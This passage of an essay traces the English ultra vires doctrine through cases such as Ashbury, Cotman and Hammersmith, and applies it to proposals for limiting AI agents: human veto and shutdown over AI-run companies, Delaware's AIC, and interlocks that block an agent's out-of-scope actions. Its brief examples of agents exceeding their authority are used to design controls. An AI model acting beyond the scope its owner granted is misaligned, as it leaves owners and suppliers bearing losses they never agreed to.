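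Kolt would also divide liability among those who develop, operate and use an agent, since any of them may have caused the harm. How it is divided matters a great deal. Unilever could sue a manager owned by one of the largest banks in the world. But if an agent on Andon's Pion platform commits a dry cleaner to a two-year supply contract, the supplier will expect the dry cleaner to pay. Whether she can recover anything from Andon will depend largely on the terms she accepted when she signed up, and software companies usually write such terms to limit their own liability.

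## Ultra vires, the legal limit on what a company may do

In Victorian England, a company had to state its objects, the businesses it existed to carry on, in a public document called the memorandum of association. The company had only the powers that its objects gave it, and anything else was ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". An ultra vires contract with a supplier was void, so neither side could enforce it, even if both had wanted it when they signed.

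The ultra vires rule was stricter than the limits on a human agent's authority. A principal can later approve a deal her agent had no authority to make, but nobody could make an ultra vires contract valid, because the company itself had lacked the legal capacity to enter into it. Companies and their lawyers took about a century to escape this limit.

### A carriage maker buys a railway

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company existed to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and equipment, and to do business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

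In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), Riche relied on the words "general contractors" in the company's list of objects. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, read those words as covering only contracts connected with engineering, because a broader reading would have let the company contract to do anything and made the rest of the list pointless. Building a whole railway fell outside the objects, so the contract was void, and even a unanimous shareholder vote couldn't have made it valid. Under the Companies Act 1862, founders could choose whatever objects they liked, but the company couldn't change them later.

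The limit protected shareholders and creditors. Someone who bought shares in a carriage maker had accepted the risks of making carriages, not those of running a railway abroad. Creditors arguably had more at stake, because the shareholders had limited liability, so a creditor could collect only from what the company still owned.

This protection harmed outsiders like Riche. Courts presumed that everyone who dealt with a company had read its memorandum, because the document was open to the public, though few people probably had. In *Re Jon Beauforte* (1953), a company with the power to make dresses had switched to making wood panels, and a supplier delivered coke, a fuel, to its factory. When the company failed, the court rejected the supplier's claim, even though the doctrine was supposed to protect creditors like him. He had received a letter whose heading described the company as a panel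 maker, and the court presumed he knew that its memorandum didn't allow it to make panels.

### How the list stopped limiting anything

No list of objects can mention everything a business has to do, such as renting an office or buying ink. The House of Lords dealt with this in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway Company* (1880), in which the Attorney General tried to stop a railway company from hiring out rolling stock to another railway. Lord Selborne held that a company may do whatever is fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" its authorized business, unless the law expressly prohibits it. This was sensible, but it made the limit harder to apply than a simple list, because people can disagree in good faith about whether an activity is incidental to something on the list.

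Founders meanwhile wrote longer lists of what their companies could do. Courts tended to treat the first item or two as the company's main business and the rest as ways of serving it, so lawyers added a clause making every item independent. The House of Lords considered such a clause in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). A company formed for rubber and tobacco estates had agreed to help underwrite 20,000 shares in an oil company, promising to take shares that nobody else bought. It ended up with 17,200 and transferred them to someone else. After both companies went into liquidation, the oil company's liquidator tried to keep the rubber company liable for the unpaid part of the share price. The rubber company's liquidator answered that buying oil shares had been beyond the company's powers.

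He lost. According to CaseMine's summary of the judgment, *Cotman v. Brougham*, the memorandum listed thirty heads of objects, including dealing in other companies' shares, with a provision that none should limit any other. Two of the judges disliked this kind of drafting because shareholders and outsiders could no longer learn from the memorandum what the company did. But a registrar had accepted the memorandum and issued a certificate of incorporation, which was legally conclusive. The judges could only suggest that Parliament change the law.

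The thirty heads at least named activities, but the memorandum in *Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) also allowed any other business that the directors thought the company could carry on advantageously alongside its existing ones. Bell Houses, a housing developer, had introduced City Wall, another developer, to a source of finance. City Wall refused to pay the fee on the ground that arranging finance was outside Bell Houses' objects. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring the business within the clause, so the limit on the directors of a company with such a clause depended on what they themselves believed.

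Parliament loosened the rule too. From 1890 a company could change its objects with a court's approval, and from 1948 it could usually do so without one. When Britain joined the European Community in the early 1970s, it had to protect outsiders who dealt with a company in good faith, and a 1989 Act let companies describe themselves as general commercial companies. Under section 31 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles, the company's internal rules, specifically restrict them. Section 39 prevents anyone from challenging the validity of something a company has done on the ground that its constitution didn't give it the capacity. Under section 40, an outsider acting in good faith can also rely on the directors' power to bind the company, whatever the constitution says, and doesn't have to check.

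American law reached much the same position. Cox and Hazen, in *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, explain that courts came to read corporate powers broadly, and legislatures then intervened, because everybody recognized that voiding contracts was unfair. Section 124 of Delaware's corporation law keeps an act valid even if the corporation lacked the power to do it. Founders in Delaware can also state the corporation's purpose as any lawful activity.

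Losing this limit did less harm than the judges in *Ashbury* might have expected. By 2006 audited accounts, directors' duties and insolvency law protected shareholders and creditors, and most of these work whatever the company's business. The objects clause had also become a technicality that let people escape bad bargains, and Ashbury, City Wall and the rubber company's liquidator all raised it to avoid paying.

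### Valid contracts and liable directors

Companies can still restrict their objects, but a breach now has different consequences. Suppose a carriage maker's articles forbid it to build railways, and its directors sign a contract to build one anyway. The contractor can enforce the contract. The directors have broken their duty under section 171 of the 2006 Act to follow the company's constitution, so the company can sue them for its loss. A shareholder who finds out before the company commits itself can ask a court to stop the deal. Under a similar rule in Colorado Statutes' *Ultra vires* (2026), the act stays valid, but a shareholder may seek an injunction and the company may take action over it.

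This puts the cost on the people who knew about the limit, which is fairer than leaving it with the man who delivered the coke. But enforcement is weak. A director may not be able to cover the loss, and the board that decides whether to sue may include the people who exceeded the limit. Shareholders are also unlikely to complain about a forbidden venture that makes money.

### Councils that bet on interest rates

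Public bodies didn't get the same freedom. Lord Templeman wrote in the House of Lords case *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) that a British council "is not a sovereign body" and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorized. The borough owed £390 million in March 1989. It had also made numerous interest-rate swaps with banks since December 1983, mainly between April 1987 and February 1989.

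In the simplest kind of swap, two parties choose a notional sum that neither of them lends. One pays interest on it at a fixed rate and the other at a rate that moves with the market. If the notional sum is $N$, the fixed rate $f$ and the market rate $v$, a council that receives the fixed rate gains

$$N(f-v)$$

a year. On £10 million at a fixed 10%, it makes £200,000 if the market rate is 8% and loses £400,000 if the rate is 14%. British interest rates roughly doubled between the middle of 1988 and late 1989, so councils that had bet on low rates owed the banks a great deal.

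The banks admitted that Hammersmith's swaps up to July 1988 were unlawful but defended some of the later ones. A statute lets councils do things incidental to their functions, much as Lord Selborne's rule does for companies. The banks argued that rearranging the interest on existing debt was incidental to borrowing. The Court of Appeal thought this might be right for some swaps, but the House of Lords disagreed. As Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)* explains, Parliament had already set detailed rules for how councils borrow, which were inconsistent with an implied power to make swaps. All the swaps were therefore void, including those with other councils.

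Banks bore most of the loss because they couldn't collect what councils owed them on losing swaps. This spared local taxpayers a large bill for bets their councils had no right to make. But voiding the swaps also reopened deals that had gone well for councils. In one Court of Appeal case, published on the free online law library BAILII, a five-year swap had ended in September 1987 with the council £384,409 ahead. The bank recovered its money even though both sides had fully carried out the agreement.

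Sorting out the payments took most of a decade. One bank had paid the London borough of Islington £2.5 million up front in June 1987. *Simple Interest Only?*, a law journal note on that case, reports that the House of Lords refused to award compound interest on the bank's claim. The Independent's *Interest rate swap money recoverable* describes how the banks in other cases first had to overturn an old rule that generally barred people from recovering money they had paid because they misunderstood the law. According to a review of *Lessons of the Swaps Litigation*, a book edited by Peter Birks and Francis Rose, the affair reached the House of Lords four times.

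An ordinary loan to a council carried much less risk. On the day of the judgment, Baroness Blatch pointed out for the government that a lender is entitled to repayment and doesn't have to ask whether a council has the power to borrow (*HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA*, 1991). Parliament had therefore chosen to protect lenders but had made no such provision for swaps, a market only about ten years old. The result was less harsh than in *Re Jon Beauforte*, because banks could have hired lawyers to check the councils' powers far more easily than a coke merchant could have checked a memorandum. The legal limit was still a poor way of preventing the swaps, since the first swap took place more than seven years before the final ruling.

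### Why councils and charities kept the limit

Company founders wrote their own objects, with help from lawyers whose job was to keep the company out of trouble. A narrow clause hurt the founders as soon as it blocked a deal, while the limit largely benefited creditors and future shareholders, who had no part in the drafting. A council gets its powers from Parliament and can't amend them. The limit on councils also had an enforcer with no stake in the swaps. Anthony Hazell, whose name is on the case, was Hammersmith's district auditor, and he appealed to the House of Lords. This difference seems the most likely reason the limit lasted longer for councils, though the cases don't prove it.

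It also matters whom the limit protects. A shareholder who dislikes a company's new business can usually sell her shares, but a resident can't sell her share of a council's debts. If the trustees of a lifeboat charity decide to open a hotel, donors can't get their money back, and the people who need lifeboats have no vote on the decision.

English law therefore treats charitable companies differently from other companies. Their trustees generally need the Charity Commission's consent to change the company's objects. Under section 42 of the 2006 Act, an outsider gets the usual protection only if he didn't know the company was a charity, or if he paid full value and didn't know the transaction was beyond its powers. Someone who receives a gift that the charity had no power to make may have to return it, but a supplier who sold the charity coke at the normal price can probably keep the money.

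Parliament has loosened even the limits on councils, and a council such as Hammersmith could not have done this itself. A 1997 Act lets a council certify certain contracts so that the other side can rely on them, and the Localism Act 2011 gave English councils a general power to do anything an individual may do, subject to other legislation.

A stated purpose can also be too broad to guide the people it binds. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) discusses the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over OpenAI, in which both sides relied on the law of charitable purpose and corporate control. He argues that a corporate form can protect the discretion of whoever is in charge without directing how they use it.

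### Companies for AI agents to run

Some authors now want to limit AI agents by giving them a company to run. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) makes the proposal closest to an old objects clause. An AI system would manage the daily business of an operating company. A holding company controlled by a person would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut it down. The operating company's articles would ban weapons work and violations of human rights. Anyone who wanted to change the company's purpose would have to justify the change publicly, consult on it and submit it to outside review. Serious breaches would immediately suspend the AI's control. Brensing is developing a trial version with a company in Cyprus.

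The rule on changes is the best part of this plan because it addresses a weakness that ruined objects clauses. The people running a company could rewrite them. The purposes themselves are less convincing. One clause forbids activities that contradict the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover subjects from hunger to the oceans, and it would be hard for a judge or a program to determine whether selling cheap flights would breach it. Another lets the operating company keep half of its net profits for stability and "capability expansion", which is an instruction to grow. European company law also generally holds a company to its contracts with outsiders, even when those contracts fall outside its objects. In practice, the holding company's veto would probably limit the operating company more than the stated purposes would.

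Brensing also describes a proposal by Okuno and Okuno to put each use of an AI model into a separate legal compartment with its own assets and rules. This would limit how much a bad decision in one line of business could harm the others, but the agent in each compartment could still have an open-ended goal.

Delaware's proposal relies much less on purpose as a limit. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, in which an AI agent manages daily affairs. A person or company must own the AIC and give it enough capital, and the AIC must keep a log and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity. Officials can suspend it, and the whole programme ends after 30 months. The proposal limits resources and duration but hardly limits scope, since banking is the only line of business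 it excludes. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee that admits companies.

The owner of an AIC wouldn't be liable for its debts unless she failed to fund it or used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends limited liability for similar entities, which it calls A-corps, partly because it would give people a reason to register their agents instead of releasing them anonymously. Chesterman (2026) is more sceptical about new legal persons for AI because humans could hide behind them. The capital requirement partly addresses this concern, but only if it is high enough to cover the agent's long contracts as well as its payments.

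### General wording for software agents

An owner who lists the permitted actions for an AI agent told to "run the shop" faces much the same problem as a Victorian founder drafting a company's objects, and the solutions look similar. The comparison is only an analogy, because an AI agent isn't a company and has no objects in law.

| Company law | Nearest equivalent for an agent running a shop |
|---|---|
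| Only the listed businesses (*Ashbury*) | Software allows only the listed actions |
| Anything incidental to them (*Great Eastern*) | The agent may also take any step a listed action needs |
| Thirty independent objects (*Cotman*) | The agent may use any of thirty tools for any purpose |
| Whatever the directors think advantageous (*Bell Houses*) | The agent may do whatever it judges good for the shop |
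| Unrestricted unless the articles say otherwise (2006 Act) | The agent has full access except to what the owner has blocked |

The *Bell Houses* row is the most worrying. A shop owner might add "and anything else you think would help" to save herself from answering questions, just as a lawyer added a similar line to a memorandum. Software could enforce most of the list before she added that line, but afterwards the agent's own judgment decides what the list allows. The last row is safer because a program can still enforce the exceptions, just as a power of attorney can give general authority but withhold the power to make gifts.

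### Void it, charge somebody or block it

When an agent exceeds its limits, the law could void the deal, as in *Ashbury*, or uphold it and make someone inside the company pay for the loss, as modern company law does. The modern approach depends on having a director to sue, and with an AI agent the loss would normally stay with its owner. That gives the owner a good reason to set sensible limits, but it does little for a supplier if the owner can't pay.

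Voiding the deal gives outsiders a reason to check the limits first, and the main objection to it was always what checking cost them. If a fraction $p$ of a supplier's contracts turn out to be void and each one costs him $L$, checking a contract is worthwhile only when the check costs less than

$$pL.$$

Suppose one in a thousand of a supplier's contracts is void, and each void contract costs him £5,000. Checking a contract is then worth at most £5, which wouldn't have bought many minutes of a lawyer's time, so it made sense for most suppliers to take the risk. A program can check a signed permission for a fraction of a penny. This weakens the strongest argument against strict limits, at least when the limit is an amount or a date and the supplier can see it.

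Software can also block a deal, so that nobody has to decide afterwards who pays. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* describes an AI agent whose attempted $24 million purchase exceeds the card issuer's credit limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal interlock" that would extend this approach to the scope of an agent's authority by comparing each action with a record of what the agent may do. It would refuse anything outside the record or pass it to a person. Such an interlock would have stopped Hammersmith's first swap in 1983 if somebody had recorded the council's powers correctly.

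*Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that it is unsettled how such a record relates to implied authority, the power to do unlisted things that a job requires. The same problem arose in *Great Eastern*. Suppose the record lists "order stock" and the agent tries to rent a freezer to keep the stock in. An interlock that blocks the rental will annoy the owner, but one that decides what is incidental will sometimes be wrong. It is safer to ask the owner, who can approve that one freezer without adding "equipment" to the list.
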